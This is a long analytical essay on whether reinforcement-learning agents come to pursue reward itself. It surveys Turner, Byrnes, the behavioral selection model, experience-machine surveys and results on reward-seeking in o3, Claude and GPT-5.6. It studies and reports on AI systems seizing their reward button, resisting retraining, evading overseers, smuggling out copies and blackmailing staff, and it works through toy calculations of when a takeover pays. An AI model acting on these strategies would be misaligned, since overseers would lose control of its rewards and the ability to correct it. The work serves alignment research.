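All of these arguments depend on the agent's present goal being about something other than reward. If the robot's goal is instead for the number in its reward cell to be as high as possible, wherever the number comes from, it scores a future by the reward it would receive at each step. R(Sₜ; Θₖ) then equals R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so the two objectives are identical and the robot tampers under either. Everitt and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the reward function depends only on the state of the world and not on later reward functions.

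It is easy to miss that an agent can keep its original utility function and still wirehead. The chess agent's original utility function, for example, is the reward that the chess program sends it. If the agent plans realistically, it won't replace that function, but it could still alter the chess program to send full reward after every move. Everitt, Filan and colleagues say in a footnote that their theorem doesn't cover this.

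Hibbard's method doesn't help either if the designers' description of the goal happens to match the reward cell in the agent's model. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, which learned from a piece of paper that its reward follows the camera, has a goal of this kind. A more accurate model helps such an agent predict which kinds of tampering will work.

Such an agent also has a reason to keep its goal. If the overseer offers to retrain it to care about clean floors, it can predict that it would then go back to sweeping for a reward of 0.6 per step. That is worse by its present goal than holding the button down for 1 per step, so it should resist the retraining if it can.

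## What reinforcement learning teaches an agent to want

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training probably wouldn't make reward the robot's goal in the first place. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The cleaning robot would be one if it reliably chose a filthy floor and a 1 in its memory cell over a clean floor and a 0.

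### What a reward strengthens

Turner starts with the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain and sets off credit assignment, the part of learning that decides which thoughts and actions to strengthen. The person had been thinking that the pizza shop was nearby and that it would be fun to see friends, so those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. If the person had also thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and the person would care a little more about reward itself. Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading, but the reward doesn't create thoughts about reward where there were none.

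A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose that before each action, the robot either thinks about its reward, with probability p, or thinks only about the floor. Let R₁ be the average reward after the first kind of thought and R₂ the average after the second. If training adjusts z = log(p/(1 − p)), a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE changes it on average by

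Δz = ηp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

where η sets the speed of learning. If both kinds of thought earn the same reward, z doesn't drift either way. If thinking about reward earns 0.2 more and η = 1, a robot that starts out doing it 1% of the time needs about 540 updates before it does it half the time. A robot that starts at one in a million needs about 5 million.

Turner sees no reason to expect an agent to think about reward early in training. If the agent is in a blue room, he sees no more reason to expect the thought "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it" than "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it", because both would accompany success equally often.

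In November 2022, Turner corrected part of the essay. He had written that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward, which he now considers not true in general. He now claims that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This leaves more room for reward-seeking, because different trains of thought could produce the same action.

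### Convergence and selection

Textbooks include proofs that some reinforcement-learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return. An agent with that policy would take any reward it could reach, including from its own reward channel, which might suggest that reinforcement learning teaches agents to wirehead.

Turner considers value iteration, which keeps a table of values for all states and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. Suppose a drug worth a reward of 1,000 is 100 steps away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the drug adds 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366, to the value of going to it. If nothing nearby is worth as much, the agent goes to the drug. By this logic, people would cross the world to take cocaine. They don't, because value iteration is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it covers every option, and an agent that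 tried every action in the real world would soon die.

Turner's conclusion that the theorems don't apply to real agents even in spirit is too strong for a robot that trains in simulation, where training continues with a new episode after a fatal action. If the simulation includes the desk and the button, the robot may well try the button there.

Another argument is that developers keep whatever earns high reward, so they select for agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass on genes. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects.

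However, this holds only while the robot has to do the task to earn the reward. Suppose the overseer also presses the button when the robot sweeps dirt under the sofa. A robot that aims at button presses then earns more than one that aims at clean floors, so R₁ − R₂ is positive and training favours the first robot. But a robot that aims at floors that *look* clean would earn just as much, so even when the reward is flawed, training need not favour a robot that aims at reward over one with another goal.

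Turner grants that AIXI would kill people and wirehead, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like AIXI. In 2022, he expected his main lessons to apply to model-based agents too. He later narrowed the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, so an agent built to plan needs a separate explanation.

### A planner and its demon

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes compares a model-based agent to a planner with desires and a "little demon" that edits those desires. The planner predicts where each plan would lead and picks the one it finds most desirable. It can't use the reward function to score an imagined plan, so it has to learn from rewards it has actually received.

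The demon knows the reward and how much the planner desired what happened, but understands nothing about the world. If the planner gave a situation 10 points of desire and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about. In an actual algorithm, the planner's desires are its value function, and the demon is the update rule that corrects it.

The planner makes the decisions, and it pursues whatever the demon's edits have made desirable so far. That may not be reward, even though Byrnes describes the whole system as a reward-maximizing agent.

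*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because their learned value function rates it as bad, although their brain's reward function would score it highly. Some people even change their reward function to match their value function. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. This is good for them, but a programmer may not want an agent that edits its own reward function.

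### Weak and strong wireheading drives

A planner of this kind could still come to desire reward. Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, wanting more reward other things equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, caring only about reward. If the human equivalent is wanting to feel good, he thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

Byrnes expects the same of model-based agents, because credit assignment gives credit to many things besides reward. An agent avoids a strong wireheading drive if credit assignment makes just one other thing desirable at some point. Avoiding a weak drive is harder. He suggests that developers might find the concept of reward in the agent's world model and lock its desirability at neutral, but nobody knows how to do this reliably.

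Whether reward becomes a goal, and how strongly, depends partly on timing. If credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward itself comes too late to get much of it. Just before the number in its cell changes, the cleaning robot might see a clean floor and the overseer's hand moving towards the button. The floor, the hand and the button are then more likely than the number to become desirable to the robot.

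What an agent wants also depends on what it learned first. Once it can predict a reward accurately, there is no error left to correct, so the first good predictor tends to keep the credit. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, the same person may learn that certain brain signals predict them equally well, but won't start craving the signals just from knowing this.

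For example, suppose the robot predicts its reward by adding two weights, one for a clean floor and one for a 1 in its memory cell. It learns about floors first, and the floor's weight rises to 1. It then learns that the cell exists and that the cell reads 1 whenever the robot gets a reward for a clean floor. Its prediction is already correct, so the cell's weight stays at 0, and the robot doesn't want to write a 1 there while the floor is dirty.

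If the robot had known about the cell from the first night, every reward would have raised both weights equally, and each would have ended up at 0.5. Writing a 1 to the cell and leaving the floor dirty would then seem half as good as a clean floor. The robot would have acquired a weak drive to wirehead without ever tampering with anything.

### The button and the wire

Byrnes wrote *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) in response to a preprint by David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. In a discussion below the post, he considered an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. He expects the agent to end up wanting the button pressed, and to take control of the button if it can. But it wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire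 behind the button, even though that would produce the same reward.

A commenter asked whether this would still be true if the agent knew that buttons have wires. Byrnes said he was imagining an agent that understands the button perfectly and has a drawer full of similar ones for its own projects. The commenter found this brittle, arguing that a very dumb agent would enjoy videos of the button being pressed, a smarter one would care about the actual button, and one slightly smarter than that would notice the wire and follow it towards the reward.

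Byrnes answered that he likes to think he is pretty smart, but he doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs. The commenter thought this might be because much of the learning happened through evolution, before any individual was born. An artificial agent that learned only from its own rewards might lack that protection.

Byrnes also noted that he was assuming the agent never stops learning. If it watches a video of the button, no reward follows, so it learns that the video isn't the real thing. Shorting the wire does bring reward, so an agent that tried it would want to do it again. Byrnes agrees that wireheading is an attractor in this sense. But until the agent has tried it, it decides whether to do so using its existing value function, under which shorting the wire means destroying the best thing in the world.

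Suppose that in the earlier example the weight for a button press is 1 and the weight for current in the wire is 0. The robot shorts the wire by accident, predicts a reward of 0 and gets 1, so with η = 0.1 the weight for current rises to 0.1. If the robot then makes enough normal presses after each accident to predict their reward accurately again, the weight for current exceeds the weight for the press after 14 accidents. With more accidents, the weights approach 1 for the current and 0 for the press, because only those values predict the reward correctly for both normal presses and accidents. A slow learner could therefore still prefer the button after a few accidents, but further experience would only push it towards the wire.

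Who is right depends on how the agent judges a plan it has never tried. If it relies on desires that change only through direct experience, Byrnes is right, and understanding the wire isn't enough to make the agent want it, just as people don't get addicted to cocaine by reading about it. A designer could instead build an agent that uses its model of the world to predict the reward number itself and picks the plan with the highest total. Cohen and colleagues' agent works this way, so once it understands the wire, it has enough reason to use it.

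Byrnes's argument also doesn't rule out an agent seizing the button. He classes this as specification gaming, the pursuit of something the reward function rewards but the designers didn't intend. But an agent that seizes the button because it wants the button pressed is wireheading in the wide sense, and the overseer has lost control of the reward even if the wire is intact.

### Learning to follow the reward

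Critics have argued that even Turner's narrower claim fails, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans or tracks reward on its own. One critic illustrated this with a choice between two levers. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no memory or input, and the left lever gives a reward of 1, so the network learns to pull left. If training stops and the experimenter swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left and gets no reward.

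Suppose REINFORCE trains a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the levers swap from time to time during training. After training, when its weights no longer change, the network might respond to a swap by pulling the wrong lever five times, getting no reward, and then changing to the other one. Since its weights are fixed, it must have learned a procedure for finding out where the reward is. The critic compared this with evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can.

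This example is a good objection to any claim that model-free training can't produce an agent that follows reward, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would wirehead. The second network, unlike the first, would follow a faked reward signal if someone fed it one. During training, though, pulling levers was its only way to produce the signal, so the example leaves open whether it would use another way if it had one.

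Others point to programs that explicitly search for high reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, and a surrounding program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The language model needn't want a high score, because the surrounding program does the selecting. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches for the moves most likely to win, but its search covers only legal moves on a board.

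Another objection is that people do optimize for reward but are bad at it. When someone refuses to enter Nozick's experience machine, the vivid thought of abandoning their family may outweigh a reward they can only vaguely imagine. A smarter agent would estimate future rewards more accurately and might enter the machine. This is possible, but it assumes that the person is trying to estimate reward. On Byrnes's account, the person cares about their family, and better estimates of reward wouldn't change that.

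### Models that already know about reward

Language models now often cheat on tests in training, for example by writing the expected answers into their code. Some people took this as proof that reward is the optimization target. In a later reply, Turner argued that they were confusing models that find an unintended way to satisfy a test with agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, which were the subject of his essay. He regards almost all the cheating so far as the first kind.

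He also does not think a model's written reasoning settles the question. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of saying "to do well", or a phrase the model picked up from texts about AI. It might also mean that the model wants reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner gave up one of his arguments, which assumed that reward-seeking would have to start early in training, before an agent knows what reward is. A language model has already learned about reward from its pretraining text when reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. The same fact weakens Byrnes's "Finders Keepers", since a model that knows about graders from the start is like the robot that knew about its memory cell on the first night.

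Turner also worries that models may have been trained on claims that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act accordingly. He now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. Disproving this prediction would require a system that chooses reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and interferes with the reward signal itself, despite never having been trained or told specifically to maximize reward. A model could fall well short of this demanding test and still be dangerous.

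### Motives that earn the same reward

The *behavioral selection model*, proposed in a December 2025 post, is a way to predict an AI system's motives by considering which patterns of thought cause the system to act in ways that help those same patterns survive training and influence its behaviour afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up by the same author, describes three prominent candidates. *Fitness-seekers* want to influence the system's behaviour after training, or want something close to that, such as reward. *Schemers* want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal. *Kludges* pursue a collection of things that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user.

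At their best, all three act the same way in training, and all of them cheat on a flawed test when cheating pays. The differences appear later. If the cleaning robot gets a secure chance to seize the button, they might act as follows:

| The robot's motive | What it might do with the button |
|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker that wants reward | Take it and guard it |
| Schemer with another long-term goal | Take it if this helps the goal, for example by preventing retraining |
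| Kludge of trained habits | Probably leave it alone, unless one of the habits leads there |

Only the fitness-seeker would be wireheading, because the schemer doesn't want reward for its own sake. According to the follow-up, a kludge is unlikely to competently carry out a kind of plan it never encountered in training.

The model predicts which motives could survive, but not which one training will produce. Its author also thinks it leaves out the important possibility that an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could matter more than selection. Once AIs can remember more and communicate better, they might also pick up motives from one another, much as people get many of theirs from their culture.

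*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of when training would favour reward-seeking. In each attempt at a task, an agent either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. It can learn to do the task perfectly with either approach, and it gets better at whichever it uses more. On a single task, training favours reward-seeking if that approach starts out more effective or improves fast enough to catch up.

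Training on many tasks gives reward-seeking a further advantage, because reasoning about what the grader will reward can help with both mazes and sonnets, while knowing how to solve mazes doesn't help much with sonnets. In the toy model, more varied training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Turner raised a similar possibility in 2022, suggesting that many different tasks might all reinforce thoughts about reward.

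The calculation with p roughly estimates the size of this effect. If N tasks all strengthen the same habit of thinking about reward, the habit grows N times as fast as it would with one task, so having ten times as many tasks makes up for the habit starting out ten times rarer.

These results assume that reward-seeking is more effective on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as specific skills do. *Physics of RL* presents them as hypotheses to test and warns against taking the details seriously. A commenter objected that the model gives reward-seeking no disadvantages. If an agent has to learn the specific skill anyway, thinking about the grader may only add work. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasizes that what a model learns can also depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first.

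Reward-seeking in this sense is also broader than wireheading. *Physics of RL* accepts that a fitness assistant could be a reward-seeker and still just suggest sensible exercises. The assistant might even behave well with no grader present, by predicting what a good grader would reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to tell apart motives that produce the same behaviour is to change what the model believes will earn reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applies this method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model. These versions came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

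The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
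|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was honest nearly all the time when it believed honesty earned reward, so testing its honesty under that belief would have revealed very little about its motives.

Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into documents because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect it is being tested. In one of their examples, a model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that. As a side effect, both sets of documents in the early version made the model break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

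The group also tested trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the trend isn't just a growing tendency to obey whatever the documents described.

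Another experiment compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. On average, switching the grader's preference moved the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. Cheating on a test and pursuing reward are different, as Turner says, but this result suggests that training a model to cheat can make it more inclined to pursue reward.

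None of these tasks gave the models a way to seize the reward channel, so the results don't meet Turner's conditions for proving him wrong. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The results do show that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to what its grader rewards than to what its developers want. More training may not undo this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns full reward, which leaves the algorithm nothing to correct.

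## How concern for human wellbeing changes the choice

Even if training makes a robot want reward, the robot may want other things too, and one of them could be that people fare well. Tomasik writes such a mixture as a weighted sum. The utility of a purely selfish agent is its own happiness, meaning its future rewards, discounted and added up. A parent's utility might instead be

utility = 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

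He adds terms with smaller weights for a spouse (0.3) and a best friend (0.1). On his account, evolution favoured caring about children and siblings unconditionally, but about partners and friends only while they reciprocate. If a spouse cheats, the weight can become negative.

The weights are only illustrations, but they show how someone can want pleasure and still turn it down. If happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a parent's is 0.6, perfect bliss adds 0.4. If that bliss would lower the happiness of each of two children by 0.5, the parent refuses, because each child's happiness has a weight of 0.5 and the weighted loss is 0.25 per child, or 0.5 in total. If only the best friend would suffer, the parent accepts, because the friend's happiness has a weight of 0.1 and the weighted loss can't exceed 0.1.

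### Who would enter the experience machine

Nozick's experience machine offers this kind of bliss. Its users float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and feel as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. According to Tomasik, people refuse the machine because it raises only the first term of his sum.

Most philosophers do say they would refuse. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put the question to English-speaking philosophers around the world. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 13% of the 1,642 who answered would enter and 77% would not. Other surveys give very different figures, depending on how the researchers describe the choice:

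| Survey | People asked | Alternative to the machine | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, 2020 | 1,642 philosophers | normal life | 13% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 students | normal life | 16% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 US adults | normal life | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 US adults | normal life, after family and friends have all entered machines of their own | 68% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | about 24 students | a maximum-security prison | 87% |
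| De Brigard, 2010 | about 24 students | life as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 82 students, choosing for a stranger | a much less enjoyable real life | 54.5% |
| Rowland, 2017 | 81 online workers, choosing for a stranger | an equally happy real life | 10% |

Nozick tried to rule out Tomasik's explanation by stipulating that everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay out to help others. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that people don't always accept this. Some of the students who refused to use the machine said they had responsibilities to others, and philosophers in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr mentioned a husband, a son and a girlfriend. Other people refuse because they doubt that the machine will work. About a third of the students who refused rejected some part of the story in one of these ways.

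Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter by comparing two groups. He told both to ignore any effects on their families and to say what would be best for themselves. In the group whose scenario had family and friends already in machines of their own, 68% would enter, compared with 42% in the other group. Much of the appeal of real life therefore seems to be the people in it. However, this is evidence of attachment rather than altruism, since someone may miss their brother's company without thinking about how he is doing.

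A preference for the familiar also affects the choice. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had always been in a machine and could now leave. In a group of about 24 who were told that a millionaire's life in Monaco awaited them outside, half would have stayed, which is only about a dozen people. To reduce this preference, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the paper behind the 2014 entries in the table, described a stranger called Boris who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside. Nearly all his best experiences had come from the machine, and a small majority of participants thought he should choose it.

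In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the experience machine story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life, and 73 of 81 people chose real life for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result badly flawed because participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

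Rowland suggests that many people value contact with reality but value pleasure more. That would explain why they choose reality when they give up no pleasure by doing so, but often choose the machine when it offers far more pleasure. How the pleasure is delivered also matters. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for a pill. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, where they could presumably still look after their children.

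The surveys are a poor guide to what a robot would do, since a robot may have no attachments and no fondness for its current life. But their results fit the idea of a weighted sum, in which a large enough gain in pleasure can outweigh other concerns.

### Adding harm to the model

The three-option model can include a second goal of this kind. As before, honest work pays 0.6 per step, and 20 steps of preparation at 0.5 lead to a takeover with a 90% chance of paying 1 per step forever. Now suppose that from step 20 on, an attempted takeover also costs the robot L per step because of the harm it does to people, whether or not it succeeds. (A guard whom the robot cripples stays crippled even if somebody then pulls out its battery.) The value of preparing a takeover becomes

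P = (0.5 + (0.4 − L)γ²⁰)/(1 − γ)

Honest work is still worth 0.6/(1 − γ), so the robot prefers it to a takeover when

L > 0.4 − 0.1/γ²⁰

At γ = 0.99, L must exceed 0.278. As γ approaches 1, the threshold approaches 0.30, the difference between the 0.9 per step the robot expects from a takeover and the 0.6 it gets from honest work.

L combines the size of the harm with how much the robot cares about it. If the robot gives each person the weight that Tomasik's parent gives a best friend, 0.1, and a takeover would harm each victim by 1 per step, harm to three people is enough to deter it. At a weight of 0.01, it takes harm to 28 people. L is also an expected value. If the robot thinks there is only a 20% chance of harm that it would count as 1 per step, L is 0.2 and it goes ahead.

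The threshold is as low as 0.3 because honest work is worth sixty presses, compared with a hundred for permanent control of the button at γ = 0.99, and because the harm continues for as long as the reward does. A more patient robot counts more future reward and more future harm, so the balance between them hardly changes.

This no longer holds if the harm happens once and is then over, such as a broken arm that heals. A single cost at step 20 has to outweigh everything the robot gains afterwards, so it must exceed (0.4 − 0.1/γ²⁰)/(1 − γ):

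| γ | Lasting harm needed to deter (per step) | One-time harm needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.278 | 27.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.298 | 298 |

A very patient robot might therefore refuse to cripple a guard but be quite willing to knock him out.

The low threshold also depends on the model's cap of 1 per step on the reward from a hijacked button. If the robot could write 100 into its memory cell at every step, a successful takeover would yield a hundred times as much reward, and L would have to exceed 89 at γ = 0.99. Designers can help keep the threshold low by using a cell that can't hold a large number, provided the robot can't replace the cell.

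An agent with a strong wireheading drive pursues reward whatever the consequences. Its L is always 0, so concern for people has no effect on it. Such concern also doesn't stop the impatient robot with γ below 0.571 from grabbing the button, because the clumsy grab hurts nobody in this model.

### How concern can fail to deter

If the takeover harms nobody, L is 0 and the original result still holds. A robot that cares about people may also look for a plan that doesn't harm them. At γ = 0.99, a harmless takeover needs only a 62% chance of success to be worth attempting, so the robot might choose a harmless plan with a 70% chance over a violent one with a 90% chance. This is much better for the overseer, but she still loses control of the reward, and the robot still doesn't sweep the floors.

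The robot may also value a measurement of wellbeing rather than wellbeing itself. Suppose the office staff rate their day on a questionnaire, the average score is 0.7 out of 1, and the robot gives the score a weight of 0.5. If breaking into the building's computers at step 20 also lets it set every score to 1, it gains another 0.15 per step. L is then −0.15, and the robot starts preparing a takeover at any γ above 0.918, compared with 0.933 for a robot that values only reward. An agent that judged the staff's wellbeing by its whole model of the world, as Hibbard proposes, would know that it had faked the scores.

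An accurate model doesn't help if the robot learned to care about the wrong thing. If its rewards usually followed a smile or a word of thanks, credit assignment may have made it value those for their own sake. Such a robot could know that the staff were miserable and smiling only because they were afraid of it, but it wouldn't count this as harm as long as they kept smiling. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that there is no sharp boundary between flattering people, manipulating them and controlling their minds, so training could lead an AI from one to the next by small steps.

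Real concern for people can even favour a takeover. If the robot believes that the staff would be better off with it in charge, L is negative, and caring more about them makes L more negative. The robot might be right about what people want but wrong about its own abilities, or it might have a theory of wellbeing that most people reject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who wanted to maximize total happiness would probably stay out of the experience machine, because from outside they could persuade others to enter. A robot with the same view could leave its own reward alone and wirehead everyone in the building.

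Finally, the robot might take the button to protect its concern for people. Quintin Pope's remark in *Reward is not the optimization target* about guarding the button, which Pope calls power-seeking, not reward-seeking, applies to kind values as much as to any others. Suppose L is 0.3 in the model, normally enough to deter the robot. The robot learns that its developers will retrain it at step 20, and it expects people to be worse off by 0.1 per step, by its own measure, once it no longer cares about them. A takeover has a 90% chance of preventing this, which is worth 0.09 per step. That reduces the net loss to 0.21, and the robot takes the button.

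### What foresight adds

Many harms are side effects. For example, a robot that cuts the power to disable an alarm may trap the overseer in the lift. If the robot can't predict this, it behaves as if L were 0, however much it cares about her. A robot that plans better would foresee the problem and look for another way to disable the alarm.

The robot also has to give weight to future harm. Harm that starts 50 steps from now counts for only 0.5% of its full size with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, but for 61% with γ = 0.99. A higher γ makes secure takeovers more attractive, but it also makes the robot give more weight to the people it would harm later.

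However, an agent can predict harm without caring about it. A robot that wants only reward can predict that the overseer will be stuck in the lift, but it would use the prediction only to work out how long she will be away from her desk. Planning helps an agent act on whatever concern it already has, but it also helps the agent find the harmless takeover or the way into the questionnaire. Whether better planning makes people safer therefore depends on what the agent learned to care about before it became good at planning.

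### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes doubts that the usual rewards would teach an AI to care about people. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions or the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. He says this covers nearly every reward function in the literature, including those trained on human ratings. His main concern is future AIs that learn and plan in a brain-like way, but he expects the same problem in language models if most of their ability ever comes from reinforcement learning.

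He expects an AI to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to follow the rules, because supervisors sometimes miss a violation. The reward function reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently, but "follow the rules" only inconsistently. The same should apply to concern for people. An overseer who sees only a robot's behaviour gives it the same reward whether it avoids harming her because it cares about her or because she is watching.

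Byrnes thinks such an AI would want to smuggle out a copy of itself, because a powerful ally outside the laboratory would help with almost any goal. If the AI wanted to wirehead, for example, the copy could blackmail the staff into setting the original's reward to the maximum. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning doesn't always find a strategy that would work.

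A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Say the robot gains 0.2 from a harmful shortcut that the overseer misses and loses 1 if she notices. It takes only shortcuts that it expects her to miss, and it is right with probability a. Its average gain per shortcut is

0.2a − (1 − a)

which is positive when a is above 83%. Training therefore favours a robot that never harms people as long as the robot is bad at predicting what the overseer will notice, and favours the sneaky robot once it becomes good at it. If being caught costs 10 instead of 1, the robot has to be right 98% of the time. Harsher penalties and closer supervision postpone the change, but better prediction on the robot's part brings it closer.

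Byrnes answers eight objections to his argument. One is that an agent would tend to learn the simpler rule "don't harm people" rather than a rule with exceptions. He replies that existing algorithms learn exceptions when they help predict reward. The program MuZero, for instance, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

Another objection is that developers could set traps, like the staged opportunities in Cotra's story about Alex. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will not sit down and wait for the police. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but didn't stop him wanting to leave. This is a good argument against relying on traps to remove a motive the AI already has. But the prisoner wanted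 his freedom before anyone punished him, whereas traps set early in training are meant to keep the motive from forming. Byrnes's case against those early traps depends on his other claim, that supervisors will always miss some violations and so teach the AI that breaking rules can benefit it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about training in which the reward function becomes smarter along with the agent. Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano meant, but suggests that AI assistants might help to catch sneaky behaviour. He concedes that they could limit how far an AI progresses from small deceptions to large ones. But they would still miss something, and he thinks even occasional misses would teach the AI to avoid getting caught. In the calculation above, good assistants might keep the robot's accuracy below 83%, and that would favour the harmless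 robot. Byrnes's conclusion therefore seems too strong if the assistants improve as fast as the agent.

He rules out MONA, the method in which later rewards never reinforce earlier actions, mainly because he thinks it would make AIs less capable. This objection gives no reason to think that a MONA agent would scheme.

The best-supported objection is that developers routinely train chatbots on human ratings, and the chatbots don't plot coups. Byrnes replies that these systems get most of their ability from pretraining on human text, and that training on ratings makes only limited changes. Training on ratings also resembles MONA, which limits long-term scheming. He is more worried about training on tasks where a program checks the answer, because models trained this way have often lied and cheated. He thinks pretraining gives a model some good behaviour, which each further round of this training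 dilutes. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 shifted towards whatever the grader rewards. This is the direction he predicts, although they did not test concern for people.

People learn from reward, yet many of them care about others. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner says that people acquire values such as caring about dogs through reinforcement learning, and that these values are why they usually don't wirehead. He also thinks most people want pleasure to some degree. If they had to choose between a pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza, he expects most would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

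Byrnes agrees that the brain learns from reward but thinks its reward function is unusual. He believes that human social and moral instincts respond partly to what a person is thinking, because something in the brain can crudely read those thoughts, so a kind thought can be rewarding even if nobody sees a kind act. If he is right, people's care for each other gives little reason to expect the same of an AI whose rewards depend only on its behaviour. But his account of the brain is a hypothesis, and he thinks the main weakness of his essay is that it doesn't explain in detail why his pessimistic argument would fail for human-like rewards.

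## What language-model agents have done

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning as they work. This *chain of thought* gives researchers a kind of evidence they can't get from rats or grid-world agents. For each case, they can ask whether the agent interfered with its reward channel or only exploited a weak test, how far ahead it planned, what it wrote about its motive, and whether any other goal held it back.

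### A chance to edit the reward code

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), an Anthropic experiment, tested direct tampering by training the company's language model, Claude, on a series of tasks that led it gradually towards changing its own reward function. Alex Turner reports on his website, TurnTrout, that Claude changed the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was clearly broken.

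Turner sees this as support for his view that reinforcement learning doesn't produce agents that pursue the reward signal itself. The result is evidence against the idea that a model will take any reward it can get. But the low rate alone doesn't show why Claude held back. It may not have wanted the reward, or it may have wanted it but cared more about behaving honestly.

Turner also points out that the experiment covers only tampering, and an agent could pursue reward without ever touching the reward code.

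### Cheating on longer tasks

METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, tried in June 2026 to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. Sol cheated so often that the result depends mostly on how METR scores the cheating:

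| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

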